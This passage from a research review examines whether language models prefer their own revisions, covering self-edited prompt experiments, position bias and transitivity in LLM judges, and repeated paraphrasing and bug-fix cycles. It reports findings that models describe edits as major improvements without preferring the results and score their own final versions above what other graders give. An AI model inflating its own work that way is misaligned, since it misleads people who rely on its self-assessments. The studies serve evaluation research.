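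The low figure for later edits is more striking because the models had already tested these prompts and chosen to adopt them. That selection should have raised the share of wins, as with the accepted answers in *Refine-n-Judge*.

If GPT-4o had chosen at random, the chance of 20 flips in 20 pairs would have been about one in a million, so it must have been choosing largely by position. Stroganov takes this as a sign that the edits had barely changed the answers, which is plausible because GPT-4o's 50th version kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic".

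But a judge with a strong position bias could also change its verdict when the order is swapped, even if the answers really differ. Stroganov repeated the check with a judge that had no self-written prompt, but it was again GPT-4o. A different model's verdicts on the same answers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

GPT-5.1 reached more decisions, but most went against its edits. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 over 20 rounds, and the judge repeatedly preferred the shorter, more focused answers that the old prompts produced. The check limited answers to 800 tokens, whereas the original experiment allowed 8,192. If the lower limit cut off some of the longer answers, that would have put the newer prompts at a disadvantage.

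The judge compared answers without seeing the prompts, so a win shows that an edit led to an answer the model preferred on one question. An indistinguishable pair is harder to interpret, because the edit may have had no effect or may matter only for other questions. For example, Grok-4 once adopted a prompt whose only change was adding "health literacy" to a list, which would hardly affect an answer about fixing a bicycle. Random variation between two sampled answers could also have hidden a small improvement.

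The test also doesn't show which prompt a model would choose if it read both. The models' notes suggest they might choose the new one. Grok-4 called the "health literacy" edit "a genuine step forward", and GPT-4o described its 50th version as a "remarkable evolution". A model can therefore describe an edit as a major improvement but not prefer the answers produced with the edited prompt.

### Rejecting edits and deciding to stop

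The models also differed in how often they rejected their own edits before adopting any. The next table covers all 54 of Stroganov's runs, nine per model. The instruction was to improve in a third of the runs and to become happier in another third, and the rest had no assigned goal. Each run was normally limited to 20 rounds.

| Model | Candidates discarded | Tests per round | Runs that the model ended | Ended when told to improve |
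|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 14.1 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2% | 18.4 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 43.8% | 5.3 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 18.1% | 5.0 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.8% | 2.7 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 2.8 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 3 |

Opus wrote 88 candidates and adopted 25, while GPT-4o wrote 252 and adopted 243. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped. The two Claude models, which discarded the most, always stopped. But Gemini discarded far more than Grok and stopped less often, so rejecting more edits doesn't guarantee that a model will stop.

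The models rarely compared versions directly. When told to improve, Opus tested two versions of its prompt on the same question 13 times over three runs. GPT-4o never did so in 531 test conversations. In 631 notes about their edits and tests, none of the models mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance, and none repeated a test to check.

How often models ended a run also depended on the instruction. They ended 15 of 18 runs with no assigned goal, but only 7 of 18 when told to improve the text. This supports the earlier point that an edit is weak evidence of a preference when the model has been told to make a change. However, each model had only three runs per instruction, so one different outcome would move its rate by 33 percentage points.

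### Do authors resist corrections to their own text?

A model might also reject good edits because it wrote the draft. Guey and Bougault tested for this by having the model that wrote each draft and outside models decide whether to accept the same verified fixes. The prompts came from IFEval, a set of 541 writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as using only capital letters.

The four models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Guey and Bougault chose mid-tier models because stronger ones would have broken too few rules. They asked for each decision three times and measured the gap between the two rejection rates:

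$$G = r_{\text{author}} - r_{\text{fresh}}$$

A positive value would mean that authors resist corrections more than outsiders do. The result was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). The interval includes zero, but the researchers caution that they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

The interval accounts for variation among drafts but not for differences in strictness between models. Author models in all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits. Outside models rejected 8.8% of edits to GPT-4o-mini's drafts and 43.6% of edits to Llama's. Llama's gap of −28.2 points is therefore probably due more to the outside models' strictness than to Llama's leniency.

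The author models rejected an edit in 39 of 255 decisions. GPT-4o-mini classified 38 of their stated reasons as objections to a flaw in the edit and one as a preference for the original. One model objected that an edit added a required name to a limerick but broke the rhyme scheme. Such an objection can be correct even when the edit passes the checking program, which tested only the explicit rules. However, a stated reason doesn't prove what caused the decision.

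The models that wrote the drafts accepted about 85% of the edits, which suggests that they usually approve of changes that fix a definite error. This is only indirect evidence about self-revision, because the edits were not the models' own attempts to improve their drafts. It also doesn't cover changes of style or argument, where nobody can verify that the edit is an improvement.

### Why agreement varies between the tests

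Agreement tends to be higher when the draft has an obvious fault. The drafts in the IFEval test broke a rule, and many of the first answers in *Refine-n-Judge* were poor. Agreement is lower when the model edits text it has already improved, perhaps because the remaining changes are smaller or more a matter of taste.

Two studies that used scores instead of pairwise verdicts show a similar pattern. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote a data analysis with a short paper. A model then graded the work on 26 criteria, and the writer revised it twice. The first revision raised the average score by 13 percentage points and the second by 5. Opus 5.5 had less room for improvement and gained only 3 points in total, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 46.

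In 21 of the 147 runs, the same model wrote and graded the work. These models scored their own final versions about 9 points higher than the other graders did. That alone doesn't show that they preferred the revision, since they could have scored their drafts just as leniently. About half of the change from round to round was also within the grader's noise. And the writers had seen the grader's comments, so they knew what would earn a higher score, unlike a model that is simply asked for a better version.

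The second study, *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), covered more revisions. Claude Sonnet 4 revised its advice to rice farmers ten times, with new data analysis in each round. Fourteen models, including Sonnet 4, scored every version from 1 to 7 without knowing which round it came from. Their average score rose from 4.78 for the first version to 6.21 after four revisions, then fell to 5.18 after ten. Twelve crop scientists also preferred the early revisions, but they rated the last version below the first. The models' average combines Sonnet 4's scores with those of 13 other models, so it doesn't show how Sonnet 4 alone rated its own work.

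Part of the difference between *Refine-n-Judge* and Stroganov's test comes from how each counts unstable verdicts. When a judge has no real preference, repeated verdicts with the versions in random order split about evenly, as Cayir and colleagues found at the stopping point. Stroganov's method would label many such pairs indistinguishable. If Stroganov had used a single verdict per pair, with the versions in random order, the 42 indistinguishable pairs would have split into about 21 wins and 21 losses, and the reported agreement over all pairs would have been 51% instead of 24%.

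The tests also differ in how directly the judge sees the edit. In *Refine-n-Judge*, the judge compares the revised text with the earlier one, so any change is visible. In Stroganov's test, the judge can notice a change to the prompt only if it affects the answer to a particular question. Stroganov's test would therefore probably produce more indistinguishable pairs, even if the same model made equally good edits in both tests.

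Differences between models are harder to establish. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new prompt in 7 of 8 decided pairs (95% interval 53% to 98%), and GPT-5.1 did so in 3 of 11 (10% to 57%). Both intervals assume the comparisons are independent, but several came from the same run, so the real uncertainty is larger. Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompts. Because these models stopped so early, there were only six comparisons of their later edits, with two wins, two losses and two indistinguishable pairs.

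A weaker model may also damage its text by revising it. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT had Claude 3.5 Haiku revise its work for 15 rounds on three tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Haiku's original versions averaged 33.7 out of 42 points, and the versions it had repeatedly criticised and revised averaged 16.3. In one case, Haiku cut a text from 205 words to 78 even when told to make minimal improvements. Because Haiku didn't judge the texts, the scores don't show whether it would have preferred the originals.

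## Are a model's pairwise verdicts consistent with one another?

A model can prefer every revision to the version before it and still prefer the original draft to the final revision. Suppose it revises the paragraph about the closed bridge twice. It prefers the first revision to the draft and the second revision to the first, but it also prefers the draft to the second revision. These three verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking of the texts fits all of them.

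A developer who compares each new version only with the previous one would accept both revisions and see no problem. The agreement rate would be 100%. If the model then changed the text back to the draft, it would also prefer the draft to the second revision. All three edits agree with the model's pairwise verdicts, but in any single ranking, at least one of them must move to a lower-ranked version. A high agreement rate therefore shows that a chain of edits improved the text only if the verdicts are largely transitive.

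Researchers have mostly tested transitivity on moral choices, purchases and answers from various models. These tests did not compare a model's own draft with its successive revisions, so they are only indirect evidence about self-revision.

### How often chance alone produces a cycle

Three texts make three pairs, so a judge that tosses a coin for each pair has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely sets of verdicts. Six of them match a ranking. The other two are cycles, one in each direction, so the judge produces a cycle one time in four.

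Larger sets are much harder to judge consistently. With *K* texts there are *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, and only *K*! of the possible sets of verdicts match a ranking:

$$P(\text{no cycle}) = \frac{K!}{2^{K(K-1)/2}}$$

Coin tosses would match a ranking for 37.5% of sets of four texts, 11.7% of sets of five and 0.24% of sets of seven.

The chance of a cycle also depends on how a tester treats order flips. If the judge tosses a coin separately for each order of each pair, and the tester counts flips as ties, half the pairs are ties and only about 3% of triples contain a full cycle. But the ties create other violations. On 37.5% of triples, the coin-tossing judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. On another 19%, it prefers A to B and B to C but ties A with C.

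A judge that ties A with B and B with C can still reasonably prefer A to C, because two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. An absence of violations also doesn't prove good judgment, because a judge that always picks the first text ties every pair and so never violates transitivity.

### Transitivity when verdicts vary

A model's verdict on the same pair can change from one conversation to the next, so researchers define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Let A be the draft, B the first revision and C the second, and suppose that the model picks B over A and C over B at least half the time. The two standard conditions are:

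$$\text{weak stochastic transitivity: } P(C \succ A) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$\text{strong stochastic transitivity: } P(C \succ A) \geq \max\{P(B \succ A),\, P(C \succ B)\}$$

If the model picks B over A 60% of the time and C over B 70% of the time, the weak condition requires it to pick C over A at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition requires at least 70%. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a specific rate, 78%, because it adds the two differences in score.

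Even a judge whose probabilities fit one ranking perfectly will sometimes produce a cycle if it gives only one verdict per pair. The table shows how often this happens under the Bradley-Terry formula when the two neighbouring pairs have the same gap in score.

| Picks the better of two neighbouring texts | Picks the best text over the worst | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
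| 70% | 84% | 15% |
| 80% | 94% | 8% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

Random variation around a single ranking would produce more cycles among closer texts, so this pattern doesn't show that the model lacks a ranking.

### Cycles among answers from different models

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often cycles occur. The researchers took answers from sets of three models to the same instructions, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each compare every pair twice in each order, and averaged the resulting preferences. The table gives the share of instructions on which a judge's preferences were not transitive.

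| Gaps in ability between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Large between the first two, small between the last two | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Small between the first two, large between the last two | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo's violations roughly doubled when all three models were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate stayed just below the 25% expected from coin tosses, however far apart the models were. Position bias probably explains this. It affected at least one comparison on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging its verdicts over the two orders often left GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference near 50%, where small variations could change which answer it preferred.

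GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where none of its preferences had changed with the order of the answers, so position bias was not the only cause. But when the researchers averaged its preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models in the full comparison. A judge can therefore rank models consistently overall while contradicting itself about particular answers, which are what a reviser works with.

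Counting cycles doesn't show how large each violation is. A judge that always prefers A to B and B to C violates transitivity whether it picks A over C 49% of the time or never. Xu and colleagues therefore also used a soft measure. For each pair among three answers, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the judge's preference from its preferences on the other two pairs, then measured how far the prediction was from the actual preference. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo judged its own answers equal to GPT-4o's and preferred GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. The formula predicts that it would also prefer its own answers to Claude's 68% of the time. The actual figure was 72%, so the preferences don't quite fit one set of scores, even though they contain no cycle.

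Newer judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are not comparable with those in the table, because they exclude triples that cannot form a cycle because one answer has already beaten both of the others.

### Can training make a judge more consistent?

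*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports far higher figures because it uses a different measure. The judge compared seven answers to each question, seeing each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The paper's non-transitivity rate is the share of answers that belong to a group in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any answer to any other, excluding groups made up only of ties. For Qwen2.5-Max, the rate was 68%. A single tie can put several answers in such a group. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, all three count. Verdicts decided by coin toss would put nearly every answer in a group.

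The researchers used Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts to train a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B. For one version of the training data, they ranked the answers within each cyclic group by number of wins and deleted the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, about a fifth of the data. The average non-transitivity rate was 64.28% for the judge trained on all the verdicts and 50.50% for the one trained on the filtered verdicts. Deleting a random fifth of the data had little effect, so the improvement came from removing the contradictory verdicts rather than from using less data.

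The filtered judge's preferences were more consistent, and so easier to rank, than those of the model that had taught it, but agreement with human verdicts rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. In self-revision, a more consistent judge could likewise make a chain of edits easier to interpret without necessarily making the edits better.

### Asking the same thing in another way

Transitivity is only one way for verdicts to fit together. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, used three checks:

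- *Transitivity*: the share of sampled sets of texts, five at a time in the main results, whose verdicts contain no cycle.
- *Commutativity*: the share of pairs on which the verdict survives an order swap.
- *Negation invariance*: the share of verdicts that reverse correctly when the question does. A model that picks the revision as better should pick the draft when asked which is worse.

They tested ten models, most of them small, on the coherence of summaries, the relevance of documents to a search, and the order of events in a story. The same model could get very different results on different checks. When Mistral-7B compared summaries, its verdicts contained no cycle in 95.1% of sets of five, against 11.7% for coin tosses. But only 59.9% of its verdicts stayed the same when the two summaries swapped places, and 51.2% reversed correctly when the question was reversed, which is hardly better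 than chance.

Position bias can make a judge look more transitive. If a tester always presents pairs in the order of a fixed list, a judge that picks the first text every time will reproduce that list as its ranking. A low cycle rate is therefore informative only if the tester also presents the pairs in reverse order.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered transitivity on summaries for all ten models. DeepSeek-chat-v2's score fell from 93.1% to 79.4%. The researchers suggest that the model may apply slightly different standards each time it reasons. Xu and colleagues also found more transitivity violations with written reasoning, although it reduced position bias.

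Changing the question can also change the size of a preference. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a person's tastes. They asked each model for the most the person would pay for one flight, apartment or hotel room. They also showed it two offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If a model's estimates are $200 for one room and $230 for another, and both rooms cost the same, its answer to the second question should be that the price of the better room could rise by $30.

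The answers were often inconsistent with one another. The researchers asked each question 15 times, averaged the answers, and looked for a set of dollar values that would fit each of nine groups of averages. They found no such set in any of the nine groups for five of the six models, and none in four of the groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels.

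In most of these mismatches, the preference differed in size but not in direction. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. The closest parallel in self-revision would be a model that scores its draft above its revision when it sees them separately but picks the revision when it sees them together. Ford and colleagues tested purchases on behalf of someone else, so how often this happens with texts is unknown.

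One of their smaller tests resembles a chain of edits. They split a gradual change in an offer into steps, asked each model to value each step, and compared the total with its answer about the whole change. For all six models, the average mismatch was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with two. The test covered only four changes, and the mismatch didn't grow steadily with the number of steps.

### One noisy ranking or several?

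Violations can come from random variation around a single ranking, or they can have a structure that randomness wouldn't produce. Yu and colleagues describe how three criteria can create a cycle without any randomness. Applied to the bridge paragraph, their example looks like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Second revision | First revision | Draft |
| Vividness | Draft | Second revision | First revision |
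| Detail | First revision | Draft | Second revision |

A judge that picks whichever text wins on more criteria can prefer the first revision to the draft, the second revision to the first, and the draft to the second revision. It would give the same verdicts every time it compared these texts.

A different judge might pick one criterion at random for each conversation. Each verdict would follow one of several sensible rankings, but the judge would have no overall ranking. Across many conversations, it would favour the first revision over the draft two thirds of the time, and the other comparisons in the cycle would split the same way.

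Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that language models often behave like this second judge. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording of the prompt and showed each pair in both orders.

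They first tested whether noise around one ranking could explain the results. In the standard models of noisy choice, each item has a fixed score, the judge adds independent random noise to both scores, and the higher total wins. All such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so the researchers measured how far the actual choices fell short of it. They then fitted a flexible curve relating an item's chance of winning to the gap between the two items' average win rates, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it to see how large a shortfall noise would produce.

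The actual shortfall was larger in nearly every case. It remained larger when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time, which rules out those two explanations. The excess was often small. On jokes, the task closest to judging writing, it was typically between 1.1 and 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

A model can fail the strong condition and still have a consistent ranking. For example, a hypothetical model might prefer a revision that only fixes a typo to the draft 95% of the time, the draft to an unrelated paragraph 60% of the time, and the revision to that paragraph 61% of the time. These preferences rank the revision first, the draft second and the unrelated paragraph last, but the strong condition would require the last figure to be at least 95%. The model fails the condition because two versions of the same text are easier to compare than two different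 texts. The results of Chawla and colleagues are evidence against a single ranking with independent noise, but they don't show that no ranking exists.

They also found cyclic preferences. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

In the second part of the study, they fitted a model that allows up to five rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice. It often predicted held-out comparisons better than a single ranking did. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent for jokes and cities. Sometimes the rankings reflected confusion about particular facts. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

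Assuming several rankings doesn't explain all the inconsistency either. One ranking fitted Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas as well as several did, yet those choices fell further short of strong transitivity than noise would predict. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish multiple rankings from noise that affects related items together.

### A stricter test of the several-rankings explanation

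A mixture of rankings, however many it contains, has to satisfy a simple limit:

$$P(C \succ A) \geq P(B \succ A) + P(C \succ B) - 1$$

If a model picks B over A 90% of the time and C over B 90% of the time, at most 10% of its rankings put A above B and at most 10% put B above C, so at least 80% put C above A. A mixture of rankings can therefore produce a weak cycle, like the two-thirds preferences of the judge that changes criteria, but it can't produce a cycle in which every preference holds 90% of the time.

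*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models against this kind of limit. The models read pairs of short scenes, each showing a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty, and chose the worse violation. The study used scenes at six levels of severity and presented each set of pairs in two orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model. It took the choice probabilities from the model's first output token instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

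In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's preferences fit a single ranking in the weak sense, meaning that it leaned toward the higher-ranked violation in every pair. This is substantial evidence of order, because if the 21 preferences in a set had random directions, they would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time. GPT-5.2's preferences fit a ranking most often, in 10 of its 12 sets.

Most of these rankings were not firm. Only 8 of the 60 sets met the stricter requirement of at least 90% on every pair, and GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of them. Reversing the order of the scenes produced a different ranking or a different pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases.

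A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of the 60 sets, fewer than a single ranking did. This is possible because a model can satisfy weak transitivity, the condition for a single ranking, without meeting the condition for a mixture. For example, a model might pick B over A and C over B 95% of the time, but C over A only 60% of the time. Those choices satisfy weak transitivity, but a mixture would require the model to pick C over A at least 90% of the time. The result counts against the explanation that Chawla and colleagues favour, at least for these moral choices. The five models answered without reasoning first, and the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so neither study can establish which explanation is right for the other's data.

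Averaging hid most of the instability. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and those rankings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the combined ranking didn't match any of the model's individual sets. A tester who pools verdicts over many writing tasks could likewise find a clear preference order that doesn't hold for any one draft.

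### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claims of coherence, in *Utility Engineering*. They gave models forced choices between outcomes in the world and fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value, to those choices. They found that the function fitted well and that the fit improved as models became more capable. If the same held for choices between texts, more capable models would be less likely to revise a text back to an earlier version.

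In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether that coherence survives small changes to the outcomes. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. One set runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. The 16 model configurations first compared the versions with one another. The models then compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair.

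In MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, models chose the better version 97.3% of the time when they compared versions of the same outcome. When the outcome is compared with a fixed alternative, a coherent model should choose it at least as often each time it improves. That held on all six steps in only 59.5% of cases. In one failure shown on the study's website, the alternative was saving an alligator's life, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose a person's ordinary happiness over it less often than it chose mild happiness.

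The 59.5% figure understates the models' coherence, because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. The best-fitting steadily rising curve explained about 93% of the variation in their choices, so most of the dips were probably small. The evidence suggests that the models' values are roughly ordered but unreliable in detail, which is compatible with the good fit Mazeika and colleagues found.

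Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini passed on 54% of ladders and the larger GPT-5.4 on 41%. Reasoning raised those figures to 74% and 59%, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 80% to 71%. In older tests by Liu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, reasoning increased violations. Differences in models and tasks could both explain why the GPT-5.4 results conflict with those tests.

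### Do close comparisons explain the disagreement?

The distance between options explains part of the disagreement between these studies. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured this distance as the gap in human ratings. Six small or mid-sized language models compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the readability verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap and the quarter with the largest.

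| Judge | Closest pairs | Most distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% |

When flips counted as ties, no judge produced a measurable share of full cycles. Nearly all the violations were triples with two ties and one win, which small differences in quality can explain. Gemma-3-4B could hardly decide close pairs, but its overall ranking matched the human one about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's.

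Brocai and Becker conclude that inconsistency on close pairs matters little for ranking a large collection of texts. Across the judges and both sets of texts, stability on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy, while stability on close pairs predicted it poorly. This helps explain how some studies can find coherent rankings while others find unstable verdicts. A set of varied outcomes contains many distant pairs, which are enough to determine the general order.

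The distance between options can't explain every inconsistency. The noise test that Chawla and colleagues used allows for near-ties, and the models still failed it. Ford and colleagues found mismatches between answers to two questions about the same pair of offers, so the distance was the same in both. Models also judged neighbouring steps on the ladders accurately even though the steps were small. GPT-5.5 had removed unclear ladders beforehand, but the steps on each ladder also differed in only one respect, whereas comparisons with the fixed alternatives required a trade-off between unlike things.

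The kind of difference between two versions may therefore matter as much as its size. If a revision adds missing information and changes nothing else, a model should judge it reliably. If a revision makes the paragraph clearer but duller, the model has to weigh one quality against another, and its verdicts may be less consistent. This is an inference from tests on other material, since nobody has sorted a model's revisions by kind of difference and measured cycles among its verdicts. The summary experiment by Zarei and colleagues also showed that similar wording doesn't identify the difficult pairs.

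A draft and its revision are usually close in quality, particularly after the first round, which may help explain why so many of the later edits in Stroganov's test were indistinguishable. Brocai and Becker's reassurance applies only partly to repeated revision. Picking the slightly worse of two similar texts once does little harm, and random mistakes over many rounds will partly cancel out. But a steady bias, such as a preference for the longer version, pushes every close decision the same way, so the small losses in quality add up.

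## Do repeated revisions move in one direction?

A chain of edits can contradict a ranking even if nobody asks the model for a verdict. Suppose a model ranks every possible version of the bridge paragraph, and each edit replaces the current version with one that it ranks strictly higher. If *u*(*V*) is the position of version *V* in the ranking, then

$$u(V_0) < u(V_1) < \dots < u(V_n), \quad \text{so} \quad V_n \neq V_0$$

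If the model ranks each revision of a paragraph above the one before, no earlier version can return. If it changes "closed" to "shut down" and later changes it back, at least one of those edits was not an improvement by its own ranking.

Such a return also limits the agreement rate. In a two-step cycle, both edits involve the same two texts, so one edit moves toward the text the model prefers and the other moves away from it. Agreement over decided pairs is therefore 50%, however consistent the model's verdicts are.

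If a model always gives the same output for the same input, and its revisions stay under a length limit, it must eventually repeat an earlier version, because there are only finitely many texts under that limit. After that, it either keeps returning the same version, called a fixed point, or cycles through several versions forever. A model that makes only strict improvements must end at a fixed point.

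A model may return to an earlier version because it ranks the two versions equally. It can then alternate between "closed" and "shut down" without contradicting its ranking, but the edits aren't improvements. A tester can check for a tie by asking the model to compare the two versions in both orders. If it reliably picks the same version, a tie can't explain the return to the earlier one.

### Paraphrasing in circles

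In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times, showing them only the latest version each time. When Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most likely token, it kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling delayed such repeats. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word, although individual sentences often did.

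Detecting near-returns requires a measure of how much two texts differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalized edit distance *d* between 0 and 1. Replacing "begin" with "start" in a 25-character sentence takes five substitutions, so *d* = 0.20.

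Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, used this distance to look for cycles of two steps. Eight models each paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, starting from text that people had written. For a chain of *M* paraphrases T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>M</sub>, the researchers defined the degree of periodicity as

$$\text{periodicity} = 1 - \frac{d(T_1, T_3) + d(T_2, T_4) + \dots + d(T_{M-2}, T_M)}{M-2}$$

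A score of 1 means that every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score must be read alongside the distance between consecutive versions. With one elaborate prompt, GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases differed by 0.33 on average from those two rounds earlier, whereas a direct paraphrase typically differed from its source by 0.68. The texts were still changing a great deal but kept returning toward earlier wording.

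In one example, a paragraph about Australia mentions "stunning landscapes" after rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7 and "breathtaking landscapes" after rounds 2, 4 and 6. "Fair compensation" and "fair pay" alternate in the same way. No version of the whole paragraph repeats exactly, because other words keep changing. So the example is inconsistent with a single ranking of the versions only if the model's preference between "stunning" and "breathtaking" doesn't depend on those other words.

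The cycles persisted at temperatures up to 1.5, and when the prompt was switched randomly among four or the model was rotated among four. As the rounds went on, each version became easier to predict from the next, until prediction worked about equally well in both directions. This suggests that each of the two versions in a cycle is the most likely rewording of the other.

### Does a paraphrase express a preference?

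A model instructed to paraphrase has to change the wording and keep the meaning, but it doesn't have to improve the wording. It can therefore follow the instruction perfectly while alternating between two equally good sentences.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both. The cycle grew from two steps to three. The model seems to return to a familiar wording as soon as the instruction allows, so paraphrase cycles are weak evidence about what a model prefers.

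Polishing is more telling, because a request to polish a text implies that the result should be better. The researchers repeated the experiment on paragraphs with several other tasks:

| Task | Degree of periodicity |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 |
| Making the text simpler and clearer | 0.83 |
| Polishing | 0.86 |
| Translating into another language and back | 0.87 |
| Switching between informal and formal style | 0.65 |

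The last two tasks go back and forth by design, so the user is asking for a return to earlier text. Polishing involves no such request, but after seven rounds, GPT-4o-mini's polished paragraphs differed little from those two rounds earlier.

Wang and colleagues also interpret the polishing result as a two-step cycle. The score of 0.86 alone can't establish that, since paragraphs that had nearly stopped changing would score just as high. Some of the changes may also come from the prompt, "Please polish the following text", which didn't explicitly allow the model to leave a good paragraph alone.

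### Bug fixes that undo each other

When a model is asked to fix errors, each edit implies that the current version is wrong, which is a stronger claim than that it could be polished. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in short C++ programs. People wrote the original programs, but after the first edit the models were partly revising their own work. The models were told that there might be no bugs and that they could answer "None".

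Cycles still appeared. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the formula `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. It called the code incorrect both times, and in each reply it criticised the formula that its edit then inserted.

Some cycles alternated between a program that passed every test and one that failed, so the two versions clearly differed in quality, although the model may have been unable to tell them apart. Cycles were more common when the model fixed one bug at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. The researchers suggest that rewriting everything helps the model keep the program's logic consistent.

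A model can also repeatedly reverse its earlier changes because it sees only the current version's faults. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan, 2026) describes an agent that set the number of reference results in its prompts to 20, cut it to 15 when the prompts became too long, and raised it to 18 when it missed results it needed. Similarly, a model might cut the detour from the bridge paragraph because the text is too long, then restore it because the information is missing.

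### Abstracts that stop changing

Other texts settle quickly. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They ran the experiment once at temperature 0 and once at the default temperature, then repeated the temperature-0 version with 15 older abstracts. GPT-5.5 started from the abstract of a published paper, so after the first revision it was revising its own text.

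A text counted as an exact fixed point if the model returned it unchanged. It counted as an approximate fixed point if two consecutive revisions each had an edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%.

| Abstracts and temperature | Reached an exact fixed point | Average steps to exact | Average steps to approximate | Unchanged in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, default | 94% | 4.66 | 2.42 | 56% |
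| 2025, temperature 0 | 100% | 2.60 | 1.38 | 92% |
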